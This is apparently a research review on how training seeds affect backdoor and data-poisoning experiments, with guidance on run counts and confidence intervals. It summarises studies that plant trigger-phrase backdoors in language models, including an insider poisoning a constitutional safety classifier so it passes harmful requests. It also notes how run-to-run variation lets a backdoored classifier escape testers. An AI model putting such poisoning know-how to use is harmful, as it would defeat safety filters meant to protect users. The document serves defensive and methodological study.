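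None of the 36 models with the lower learning rate reached an attack success rate of 60%, while 16 of the 36 with the higher one did. If the learning rate made no difference, all 16 successes would fall on the higher rate by chance about once in 65,000 experiments. That figure overstates the evidence because several successes came from the same setting and are probably related. At least five different settings produced successes, and five settings would all favor the higher rate by chance once in 32 experiments. For half of the comparisons, Sun and colleagues could not verify that the two models had the same seed.

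### Similar totals from different settings

At the higher learning rate, three of the nine settings succeeded with 50 poisoned examples and five with 100 under the first seed. Under the second seed, four succeeded at each count. The totals are similar, but they do not show which settings succeeded. No setting succeeded on the task of writing a long narrative, so all the successes came from the six settings on the other two tasks. With 50 examples, three of those six succeeded under the first seed and four under the second, so at least one must have succeeded under both.

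| Poison count | Successes, first seed | Successes, second seed | Settings that succeeded under both | Settings that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 3 |

At both counts of poisoned examples, at least one setting therefore succeeded under one seed and failed under the other. With 50, as many as five of the six settings may have changed outcome.

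As with the targets in the image-classifier trials, a total of about four successes could come from four settings that always succeed or from six that each succeed about two thirds of the time. In the second case, finding no backdoor in one model is only weak evidence that the next model trained on the same data has none.

The two seeds would also have led to different conclusions about the poison count if each had been used alone. When the count doubled from 50 to 100 examples, successes rose from three to five with the first seed and did not change with the second. Together, the seeds give 7 successes out of 18 with 50 examples and 9 out of 18 with 100, too small a difference to show whether the count matters.

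Some settings may have changed outcome because of sampling error rather than training. The weakest successful attack had an ASR of 61%, or 55 responses out of 90. Near the threshold, sampling error is about 5 points, so a second set of responses from the same model could have reversed the outcome. Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens in their main set of 108 Llama models. They generated responses three times without retraining. Their audit identified the correct task for 56, 55 and 53 models, but 14 models switched between correct and incorrect results.

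An experiment by Sun and colleagues with three training seeds shows a similar pattern. They tested whether shortening the poisoned responses, without removing any of the inserted content, would raise the ASR in eight settings on the long-narrative task. The results for individual settings varied with the seed. ASR rose in seven settings under the first seed, in four under the second (and fell in the other four), and in all eight under the third. It rose under all three seeds in only four settings. The median changes looked more consistent, at 18, 17 and 31 points respectively. For the median change over all 24 comparisons, Sun and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 8 to 47 points, resampling related results in groups to account for their dependence.

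Seeds sometimes had little effect. In 18 settings with LoRA adapters, Sun and colleagues compared how much their detection score changed when they retrained the model and when they only resampled its responses. The score is the largest share of responses that contain the same new string. Its median change was 3.9 points between training seeds and 3.3 points between sets of responses from the same model. Since responses from a retrained model also contain sampling noise, the retraining itself probably added little. About two thirds of these attacks were successful, so this result is less informative about weaker attacks.

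### A success criterion fixed in advance

Sun and colleagues set the success criterion for the 72-model experiment before they had any results. At least four of the nine settings had to reach an ASR of 60% under the first seed with 100 poisoned examples, and those settings had to cover at least two tasks and two forms of content. The experiment met this criterion, with five settings reaching 60%.

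Fixing a criterion in advance limits what researchers can choose after seeing the data. Otherwise, with two seeds, two poison counts, two learning rates and an adjustable threshold, they could report whichever combination looked best. A criterion is most credible when results can fail to meet it, as happened with another criterion in the same paper. Sun and colleagues tried to build a classifier that would recognize when the poisoned task was missing from the audit's list, and required it to abstain in at least half of such cases. They report that it failed, abstaining in none of the nine test cases.

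The criterion does not make one seed more informative. If each of the six settings on the two workable tasks had a one-half probability of success per run, at least four would succeed in 34% of experiments, meeting the criterion by luck. If the probability were two thirds, the experiment would fail the criterion about a third of the time. The requirement to cover two tasks and two forms of content added nothing, because each task and each form appears in only three of the nine settings, so any four settings cover at least two tasks and two forms.

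Sun and colleagues designed two of their detector's rules after looking at false alarms on their clean models, so, as they point out, these models are not an independent test of the rules. The audit flagged one of the 30 clean models, but the false-alarm rate on new models may be somewhat higher.

### Three trials per set-up

A constitutional classifier screens requests to a chatbot for harmful content. Developers train it on examples they generate from a written list of rules. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an insider could make such a classifier fail to flag harmful requests that contain a secret phrase. They trained LoRA adapters for the open model Qwen3 8B on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples and added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones. They ran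 three trials of each of these 12 set-ups, for a total of 36 runs.

Each trial poisoned a different random selection of examples. At the two smaller dataset sizes, each trial also drew its own ordinary examples from the full set. The three trials at the largest size all used the full set, so their ordinary data was the same. That alone could make their results agree more closely than those at the smaller sizes, since Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the training data was the largest source of variation in ordinary learning tasks. At the smaller sizes, both selections changed together, so the spread can't be attributed to either.

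Bowers and colleagues show the spread by plotting each trial as a separate point, without giving standard deviations. This is a good choice with three trials, because readers can see every result and won't mistake the points for a confidence interval. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate was about 100% at all three sizes, which they call reliable. By the calculation used for the pretrained models, nine successes in nine runs support an average probability of at least 0.72 that a run succeeds across the sizes, but the three successes at any one size support a lower bound of only 0.37.

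They conclude that the required number of poisoned examples does not grow with the dataset. As with the pretrained models, success at every size doesn't establish this, because the smallest dataset might need 8 examples and the largest, which is four times as big, might need 32. The conclusion therefore depends on the runs with 8 and 16 examples, where the results of a partly effective attack may vary most between trials.

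Bowers and colleagues also added harmful examples with a slightly altered version of the secret phrase, correctly labelled as harmful, to teach the classifier to respond only to the exact phrase. The backdoor then needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32, a larger effect that is easier to distinguish from variation between trials. These additions often kept the classifier as resistant to other attacks as an unpoisoned one, but Bowers and colleagues describe this benefit as unreliable. Three trials can show that results differ, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often the benefit would fail to appear.

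When comparing resistance, they excluded poisoned models whose backdoor had not worked. This suits their question, which was whether testers would notice anything odd about a classifier with a working backdoor. But the failed runs would have to be included to estimate the probability that an insider who tries once gets a classifier that has a working backdoor and also passes the tests.

### Full runs instead of checkpoints

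To study the effect of dataset size, Bowers and colleagues completed separate training runs on 33,000 examples, half as many, and a quarter as many. They could instead have trained once on 33,000 examples and tested checkpoints saved a quarter and half of the way through. With one trial at each size, the two smaller runs add 75% to the amount of training.

Separate runs take more compute than checkpoints from a single run, but they give a cleaner comparison. Three checkpoints from one run share the same initial values and early examples, so an unlucky start would affect all of them. A checkpoint halfway through has also been trained on only about half of the poisoned examples, so the poison count would change along with the amount of ordinary data. The learning rate commonly falls towards the end of training, and when it does, a half-finished run differs from a finished run on half the data.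 Separate runs avoid these problems, but they can't show when during training a backdoor appeared.

### One trial on an internal classifier

Bowers and colleagues then repeated part of the work on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, with a dataset similar to that of an internal classifier. They trained three models, one each with 0, 32 and 128 poisoned examples, and added an equal number of examples with an altered phrase to each training set. The backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test inputs in the model trained with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 in the model trained with 128.

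The result for 128 examples shows that the attack can work on this classifier. The 67% with 32 examples is much less informative. Its sampling error is under 5 points, but if this classifier varied as much between runs as Lelle's adapters did with 22 poisoned examples, a second run could easily end at 40% or 95%.

Bowers and colleagues did use other runs for comparison in one place. Some poisoned models' results on an easy set of attacks might have looked suspicious by themselves, but they note that unpoisoned models also occasionally fail on this set. This variation helps an insider, because a tester who sees a slightly weak classifier can't tell a backdoor's side effect from an ordinary difference between training runs.

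## Why the same setup succeeds under one seed and fails under another

Several rules can fit the same training examples, and only unusual inputs show which one a network has learned. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from English grammar, in which a model learns to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. The model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, and in every training question these are the same word. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" they differ, and only moving the main one gives a correct question. Models trained on the same sentences with different seeds can learn different rules.

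A small early advantage can decide which rule a network learns. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which strengthens any rule that the initial weights or the first batches happen to favour. With the usual loss function for classifiers, an example pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. The strength is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once one rule fits the training examples, hardly any error is left from which the network could learn another.

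Something similar could happen with poisoned data. Suppose 20 prompt injections in a training set contain a trigger and are labeled "harmless". A classifier can fit them by linking the trigger to the label or by memorizing the 20 texts. Training loss is low in both cases, but the backdoor works on new injections only if the classifier has learned the link. This could plausibly explain why attacks succeed in some runs and fail in others. The best evidence for it comes from ordinary training, where researchers have been able to run hundreds of seeds.

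### Similar losses, different abilities

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models that differed only in seed. The training text stated geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, mostly without coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two regions.

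The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Differences in loss explained only 17% of the variance in accuracy. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question predicted failure no better. The typical model answered 89% of those questions correctly, and many of the models that did so failed the mixed test.

The differences arose well before the end of pretraining. Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 266 models from the point where it had first reached the same loss as the others. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45% and correlated strongly (0.84) with the results from the finished models. They also trained two weak models to imitate the internal activations of a strong one, which raised their accuracy from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Imitating the strong model's outputs on ordinary text left both at 7%. Two networks can therefore behave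 almost identically on ordinary inputs and still differ internally in ways that affect the results of later fine-tuning.

On the mixed test, 216 of the 278 models did no better than models never trained on the two regions together, 47 did slightly better, and 15 reached 30% or more, so the results do not divide cleanly into two groups.

### Initial weights and data order

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* tested every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders on each of three small language tasks. Only the 2,048 weights in the last layer, out of 340 million in total, started from random values. On a paraphrase recognition task, the scores of all 625 runs had a standard deviation of 0.061. Fixing the initial weights lowered it only to 0.058 on average, and fixing the data order lowered it only to 0.059.

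Squaring these figures shows that the initial weights alone accounted for about 10% of the variance and the data order alone for about 6%. Most of the variance therefore came from particular combinations of the two, or from noise that neither seed controls. The paraphrase scores also formed two groups, because some runs failed during training and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer.

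Yang and Park found the same pattern when they crossed the initial weights and data orders of ten of their seeds. The seed with the best original score (41%) averaged only 15% when they combined its initial weights with other data orders, and 18% when they combined its data order with other initial weights. Over all ten seeds, the original score predicted neither average. They conclude that success depends on the combination of initial weights and data order. But they trained each combination only once, and Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that training the same combination again might have given a different score. Yang and Park's results therefore can't separate the effect of the combination from random variation that neither seed controls.

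In pretraining, too, varying either the initial weights or the data order alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five models with 300 million weights for each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been 0.0105. With five models per condition, each measured standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the results can't show which source matters more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the two sources had similar effects on how models handled unfamiliar inputs, while accuracy on familiar ones hardly changed.

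The largest public collection of repeated pretraining runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss spiked during training. Individual answers were much less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two seeds of the same model typically agreed at about 0.5. The success of an attack on one particular input could therefore depend on the seed even if the model's average accuracy does not.

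Each of these seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order, but PolyPythias also includes models with 160 million weights that were meant to change only one of the two. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared such models and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than initial weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released models meant to differ only in their initial weights had the same initial weights and data order as the original model. By the end of training, their weights were still about as far from the original's as those of models with a different data order. This divergence is another example of training amplifying a small disturbance. If the comparison in the first paper used these releases, it provides little evidence about the effect of initial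 weights.

For a poisoning experiment, varying either the initial weights or the data order is probably enough to reveal that an attack is unstable.

### Runs that cluster into failure and success

Zhao and colleagues studied why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump comes from the size or the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from many seeds per size, 250 for a counting task and 200 for addition. The addition models learned from numbers with up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

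At many sizes, the addition models fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy on the longer numbers and one with high accuracy. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. Successful runs first appeared abruptly there, once a model had enough layers or enough parallel units per layer.

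The grammar task, with 80 seeds per condition, produced both kinds of distribution. Most three-layer models scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The six-layer models were more likely to follow one rule consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they followed.

Because pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further from 80 seeds. The training data were news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most models scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the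 score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. This experiment is the closest parallel to a poisoning study because the share of relevant data changed while the model stayed the same, although "success" mostly meant learning the format.

Scoring can create artificial clusters because an answer counts as wrong until every part is right, so a gradual improvement may look like a jump. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the test questions as well, which changes continuously. The test losses still formed clusters, and for the 10% mixture a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). But the training losses of 80 models had one smooth peak, so they did not show that the models had learned different things.

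### The mixture formula

When runs form two clusters, the average depends on how many runs succeed and on how good the successes and failures are. If q is the run success probability, then

mean ASR = q × (mean ASR of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (mean ASR of failed runs)

A mean ASR of 50% can come from ten backdoors that each work on half of the inputs, or from five that always work and five that never do. Listing the ten ASRs shows which case occurred.

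The formula also shows that an average can change for different reasons. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The mean of the successful runs rose throughout, so the fall came entirely from a lower q. Similarly, if a poisoning study found that a larger model had a lower mean ASR, the backdoors might be weaker, or fewer runs might have produced one.

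A smooth change in q can look like a sudden threshold. Suppose an attack either works perfectly or not at all, and q is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 poisoned examples. A researcher trains one model at each count. The chance that the attack fails up to some count and succeeds at every higher one is 57%. The results then look like a sharp threshold, although q rises by the same amount at every step. The apparent threshold would also move when someone repeated the experiment:

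| Apparent threshold | Chance of this result |
|---|---|
| Between 10 and 20 examples | 9% |
| Between 20 and 30 examples | 20% |
| Between 30 and 40 examples | 20% |
| Between 40 and 50 examples | 9% |
| No threshold, because a success precedes a failure | 41% |
| No threshold, because all five runs agree | 2% |

Two research groups could therefore report thresholds of 15 and 45 examples for the same attack without either having made a measurement error. Giving all five models the same seed would not help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, one seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes. In this example, it would also produce different shuffled orders for different poison counts.

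### A grokking study with up to 300 seeds

Grokking is generalization that appears abruptly, long after a model has fitted its training data. Ootani studied it in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (July 2026), using a language model with only 11,856 weights, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Most of the tasks asked for the last digit of a calculation, such as 2 for 7 + 5. Ootani counted a run as successful if its accuracy on calculations outside the training data reached 70% at any point. This criterion is looser than the definition of grokking because it ignores delay. In one set of ten runs that Ootani plotted, generalization followed memorization fairly closely.

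Ootani's rule was to use at least ten seeds per claim, although one table of early results has only three to five per condition. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only things like the choice and order of the training examples. Within each experiment, Ootani also fixed the numerical environment, meaning the processor type and the number of threads (parallel streams of calculation), because changing either alters the order of additions and so the rounding. To compare two environments, Ootani ran the same seeds in both and counted how many outcomes changed.

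Ootani had first noticed three striking effects that later experiments did not support:

- **A limit on what the model could learn.** The model seemed unable to learn the last digit of a × b + c × d. With about 8% of all possible inputs in the training data, none of ten runs succeeded. With 30%, all ten did.
- **An effect of the thread count.** Changing the number of threads seemed to cut the success figure from 95% to 55%. Over 300 paired seeds, 74 runs succeeded with one thread and 81 with four.
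- **An effect of the graphics processor.** The model seemed to learn much worse on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one, with 45% against 95%. Over 100 paired seeds, 85 runs succeeded on the graphics processor and 86 on the ordinary one.

Ootani describes all three as seed confounds, but that doesn't fit the supposed limit. Runs with ten different seeds had all shown it, and more training data refuted it. Repeating an experiment with different seeds protects against an unlucky seed, but it can't show whether a different setting would have changed the result. Weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, was just as important. On simple addition, 20% of runs succeeded without it, 90% with a moderate amount and none with a large amount.

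The thread and processor effects better show what repetition can do. For the thread count, the 95% interval for the true difference is about −7 to 2 percentage points, which rules out a drop of 40 points. Ootani calls the original percentages success rates, but if they came from one seed, they were probably accuracies.

Yet changing only the thread count changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. One seed went from 80% accuracy to 0%, and another from 25% to 100%. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the run success probability stayed about the same. Drawing new seeds would have been expected to change about 115 outcomes, so the seed still had some influence. Changing the processor altered 19 of 100 outcomes, not far below the 25 expected from new seeds.

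Ootani's early results also show that three seeds can be misleading. On a related task, with 20% of the possible inputs in the training data, none of the first three runs succeeded, but three of a later ten did. If the true probability of success is 0.3, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

### How far this carries over to poisoning

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ootani poisoned a model, so their results show that two clusters can arise from ordinary differences between seeds, but not that backdoors usually behave this way. Their tasks required models to work out a procedure, such as adding numbers, and a partly correct procedure is often useless. But a trigger can be as simple as a yellow square or a rare word, and a network may learn it gradually. Ootani leaves open whether rounding differences matter as much in large models.

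Existing poisoning results are mixed on whether runs split into successes and failures or can also land in between. Carlini and Terzis's 5-million-parameter models look like a split, since they learned the backdoor in some runs and hardly at all in others. The WaNet results may be another example. Tajalli and colleagues describe two of the five backdoors as weaker, and these also left smaller traces in the network, scoring 5.5 and 6.6 on one measure compared with 8.9 to 9.6 for the rest. But even the weakest WaNet backdoor worked on most images, so it hardly counts as a failure. Lelle's three adapters with 19 poisoned examples, by contrast, all had half-working backdoors.

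To show that ASRs form two clusters, researchers would need several dozen runs at a single poison count in the transition zone, varying only the seed. Mixing targets or triggers could also produce clusters, since some make the attack easier than others. Each run would need enough test inputs to keep sampling error from obscuring the gap between clusters, and the researchers would have to publish every ASR rather than the mean. They should also measure something continuous, such as the probability the network assigns to the attacker's label. ASR counts only whether this label ranks first, so backdoors whose strength varies smoothly could still have ASRs near 0% or 100%.

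If there are two clusters, few runs should fall between them. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to look at ASRs between 40% and 60%. If ASRs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the chance that none of n runs would land in that range is 0.8ⁿ. For 30 runs this is about 0.1%, so an empty middle would be strong evidence against an even spread. For three runs it is 51%, so an empty middle would be only weak evidence.

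Three runs can also miss clusters that exist. If half of all runs succeed, all three land in the same cluster a quarter of the time. An apparent split may also be due to chance. Lelle's Llama adapters had ASRs of 30%, 90% and 97%, which looks like one failure and two successes. But if results are spread evenly, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and the highest, so it would be at least this close to one end about a fifth of the time.

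### Very weak and very strong poison

The amount of variation should depend on how strong the poison is. When there are two clusters, the between-run variance is

q × (variance among successes) + (1 − q) × (variance among failures) + q(1 − q) × (gap between the two means)²

The last term is largest at q = 0.5. If successful runs have an ASR of 100% and failed ones 0%, the standard deviation there is 50 points. It falls to 22 points at q = 0.05 or 0.95, and to 10 points at q = 0.01 or 0.99. A small experiment may show no variation. At q = 0.05, there is an 86% chance that three runs will all fail, making the attack look consistently harmless.

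The seed probably matters most when the poison is neither very weak nor very strong. Very weak poison probably contributes too little to the training error for the network to learn the trigger under any seed, while very strong poison affects every run in nearly the same way. For example, if 5% of the data are poisoned and the network trains on batches of 128 examples, the average batch contains about six poisoned ones, whatever the order. At intermediate strengths, linking the trigger to the attacker's label may be only slightly easier or harder than memorizing the poisoned examples individually, so small random differences can decide whether the attack succeeds.

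Yang and Park's results fit this pattern. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The three borderline models varied most, with gaps of 17 to 21 percentage points between each model's best and worst results. The gaps were 3 and 5 points for the two poor models, and 4 and 11 points for the two good ones.

The strength of the poison depends on more than the number of poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues repeated four attacks with several seeds, poisoning 5% of the data in each, and only WaNet's results varied widely. Its slight warping of the image may be harder to learn than a visible patch, so the same share of poisoned images could leave it in the transition zone.

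An attack success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it has less room to vary across seeds when its mean is near either limit. With a mean of 50%, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 points, but with a mean of 98% it can't exceed 14. Low variation at both extremes is therefore not evidence that runs fall into two clusters, since backdoors that get stronger gradually would also vary less there. Telling the two explanations apart takes many runs in the middle of the range, where most published studies have three or fewer.

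## How many runs an attack success rate needs

Three runs are enough to support some claims about an attack but far too few for others. The table shows how many runs are needed to support common claims.

| Claim | Runs |
|---|---|
| The attack can work | 1 success |
| The attack works in about half of all runs, to within 10 points | about 96 |
| It works in more than 90% of runs | 29, if all succeed |
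| It works in more than 95% of runs | 59, if all succeed |
| An outcome that occurs in 20% of runs will appear at least once | 14 |
| A defence lowers the run success probability from 80% to 50% | 36 to 39 with the defence, and as many without |

All but the first row use a 95% confidence level. The last row also has 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The runs are assumed to be independent, and a run counts as a success if its ASR reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

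### What a single run can show

A single run with a high ASR proves that an attack can work in that setup, provided a clean model doesn't behave the same way. It also disproves any claim that the training method is immune to the attack, even if every other run fails.

A single run gives little information about how often an attack succeeds across runs. By the calculation used for the pretrained models, one success in one run is compatible with any per-run success probability above 5%, and one failure is compatible with any below 95%. A single failed run therefore can't show that an attack is harmless or that a defence stopped it.

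### Estimating how often an attack works

If an attack succeeds in k of n runs, the estimated run success probability is k/n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. An interval of ±10 percentage points for an attack that works about half the time therefore requires

1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.10, so n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.10² = 96

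An interval of ±5 points takes four times as many runs.

With few runs, it is a mistake to use k/n in place of p in the standard error. Three successes in three runs would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p. It includes every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of k/n, and its limits are

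(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

Two of Lelle's three Llama adapters had an ASR of at least 80%. The Wilson interval for the probability that a run reaches this threshold is 21% to 94%, so three runs leave it very uncertain. For the Adap-Patch attack on image classifiers, 13 of 15 runs reached 80%, which gives an interval of 62% to 96% if the runs for the three target classes are pooled.

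The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a value of p if a count at least as high as k, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For 13 successes in 15 runs, it goes from 60% to 98%. It is wider than the Wilson interval, but it contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever that value is, while the Wilson interval falls slightly short for some values. The Wilson interval is a good choice for describing how often an attack works, but the exact interval is safer when a conclusion depends on one of the limits, as a claim of reliability does.

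### Showing that an attack is reliable

An attack that works in exactly 90% of runs succeeds n times in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29, so 29 successes without a failure are enough to conclude that the probability exceeds 90%. The same calculation gives 59 runs for a success probability above 95%.

Researchers can also plan for some failures. They can still claim more than 90% after 46 runs with one failure or 61 runs with two. Claiming more than 95% requires 93 runs with one failure or 124 with two.

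An attack that works in 95% of runs has only a 23% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires 29 successes in a row. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes that developers publish how often their training setups fail, and calculates how many runs a more dependable test would need. If a setup fails in 5% of runs, the test needs 128 runs to have an 80% chance of showing, at 90% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than 10%.

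Failed runs need to be counted, because a setup can have a high average and still fail often. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on unpoisoned data to detect false answers, with 59 runs in each of 36 setups. A run failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers, was below 70%. In one setup the mean was 88.4%, yet 12 of the 59 runs failed, some with near-chance accuracy. Of the 27 setups with a mean above 70%, 15 failed in more than 10% of runs.

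The result also depends on the threshold. In 59 runs of one setup, none failed at a threshold of 50%, 24 failed at 55% and 46 failed at 70%. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could make the same setup look reliable or unreliable.

Reliability on one task may not carry over to another. A setup that never failed in 59 runs on the original questions failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues retrained it on dialogues. An attacker or defender working with different data therefore needs new runs.

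### Seeing a rare outcome at least once

Sometimes the unusual run matters most. For example, a defence might usually remove a backdoor but leave it intact in one run out of five. If an outcome has probability q, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it requires

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − q)

If an outcome has a probability of q = 0.2 in each run, 14 independent runs are needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. Three runs miss it with probability 0.8³, or 51%. An outcome with a probability of 10% needs 29 runs, one with 5% needs 59 and one with 1% needs 299.

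The first two numbers match those for reliable attacks because the calculation is the same. If 10% of runs failed, 29 runs would very probably include a failure, so 29 runs without one are evidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

A pilot experiment with few runs can easily miss rare bad ones. Knopov and Shvai (2026) examined this in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, using a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in their seed. In 60% of cases, ten randomly drawn classifiers included none of the worst 5%.

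### Showing that a defence works

To show with 95% confidence that an attack gets past a defence in fewer than 10% of runs, researchers need at least 29 defended runs, with the attack failing in all of them. They also need undefended runs to measure how often the attack works without the defence. An attack that works only half the time would fail in all three runs of a three-run experiment one time in eight, even if the defence did nothing.

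To show that the defence lowers the run success probability at all, they have to compare the two groups. The usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and p̄ is their average. The first term in the square brackets sets how large the observed difference must be to count as significant, and the second adds enough margin for 80% of experiments to reach that size. For 50% and 80% the result is 39 runs per group. A simpler version, which uses the second square root in both terms, gives 36. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small counts, needs about 45.

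Smaller effects take many more runs. Telling 50% from 70% requires 93 per group, and telling 50% from 60% requires 388.

With three defended and three undefended runs, a difference in attack success can't be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, even if the attack succeeds in every undefended run and no defended one. If the defence had no effect, the three successes would all fall in the undefended group with probability 1/20. Counting the opposite result as equally extreme gives a p-value of 0.10. With four runs per group, the same pattern gives 0.03.

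Comparing ASRs directly can take fewer runs, because sorting each run into success or failure discards information. If ASRs have a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups, about seven runs per group can detect a 30-point difference in the mean, by the formula under "Estimating a mean ASR" below. This advantage disappears when every run has an ASR near 0% or 100%. A lower mean also doesn't show how often the attack still works.

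### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

Authors often claim that a defence doesn't harm clean accuracy, or that an attack works equally well on two models, because they found no significant difference. With few runs, this is weak evidence, since a real difference would probably have gone unnoticed. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin below which a difference has no practical importance. At the 5% level, the two conditions count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within that margin.

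Knopov and Shvai applied this test to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The score was an AUC for recognizing unfamiliar images, and the margin was 0.01. The measured difference of 0.006 was within the margin, but its interval extended beyond it, from −0.032 to 0.043. They estimate that two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and that an 80% chance would take 12 runs per method even if the two methods were identical.

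### Estimating a mean ASR

The number of runs needed for a mean ASR depends on the standard deviation between runs, s, which researchers usually have to estimate from a pilot experiment. For an interval of ±E,

n = (1.96 × s/E)²

If s is 20 points, an interval of ±10 points takes about 16 runs. The exact answer is 18, because with so few runs the multiplier is slightly larger than 1.96.

To compare two conditions with n runs each, note that the difference between their means has a standard error of s√(2/n). The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 80% power, the true difference D must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving D = 2.8 × s√(2/n) gives

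n = 15.7 × (s/D)²

The required number of runs therefore quadruples when the difference halves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. It takes 16 seeds per condition to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 to detect 3 points and 99 to detect 2 points.

### How far to trust a pilot experiment

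The table shows how uncertain a pilot's estimate of the standard deviation is. In each row, the estimate is 20 points and the researcher wants to detect a 20-point difference in ASR, which takes 16 runs per condition if the estimate is correct. The ranges are 95% intervals and assume that ASRs follow a normal distribution. The first two ranges are capped at 50 points because the standard deviation of an ASR can't be higher.

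| Pilot runs | Range for the true standard deviation | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 to 50 points | 5 to 99 |
| 5 | 12 to 50 points | 6 to 99 |
| 10 | 14 to 37 points | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 15 to 29 points | 10 to 34 |
| 30 | 16 to 27 points | 10 to 29 |

Lelle's adapters show how misleading a pilot with three runs can be. To detect a 10-point difference, someone would plan about 7 runs per condition if their pilot was the three runs with 19 poisoned examples, but about 111 if it was the three with 22. Pooling the variances from all five counts from 18 to 22 gives a standard deviation of 19 points and about 58 runs per condition. Pooling assumes that the true variation is similar at these counts, and it probably overestimates the variation slightly here because Lelle singled out this range for its high variance.

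Pilot runs tend to make experiments too small because they underestimate the standard deviation on average. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) discuss this in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a guide for reinforcement learning researchers. With five runs, the measured standard deviation is on average 6% too low, but a moderately unlucky pilot underestimates it by 40%. In their example, such a pilot leads the researcher to plan 7 runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm, and then more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes.

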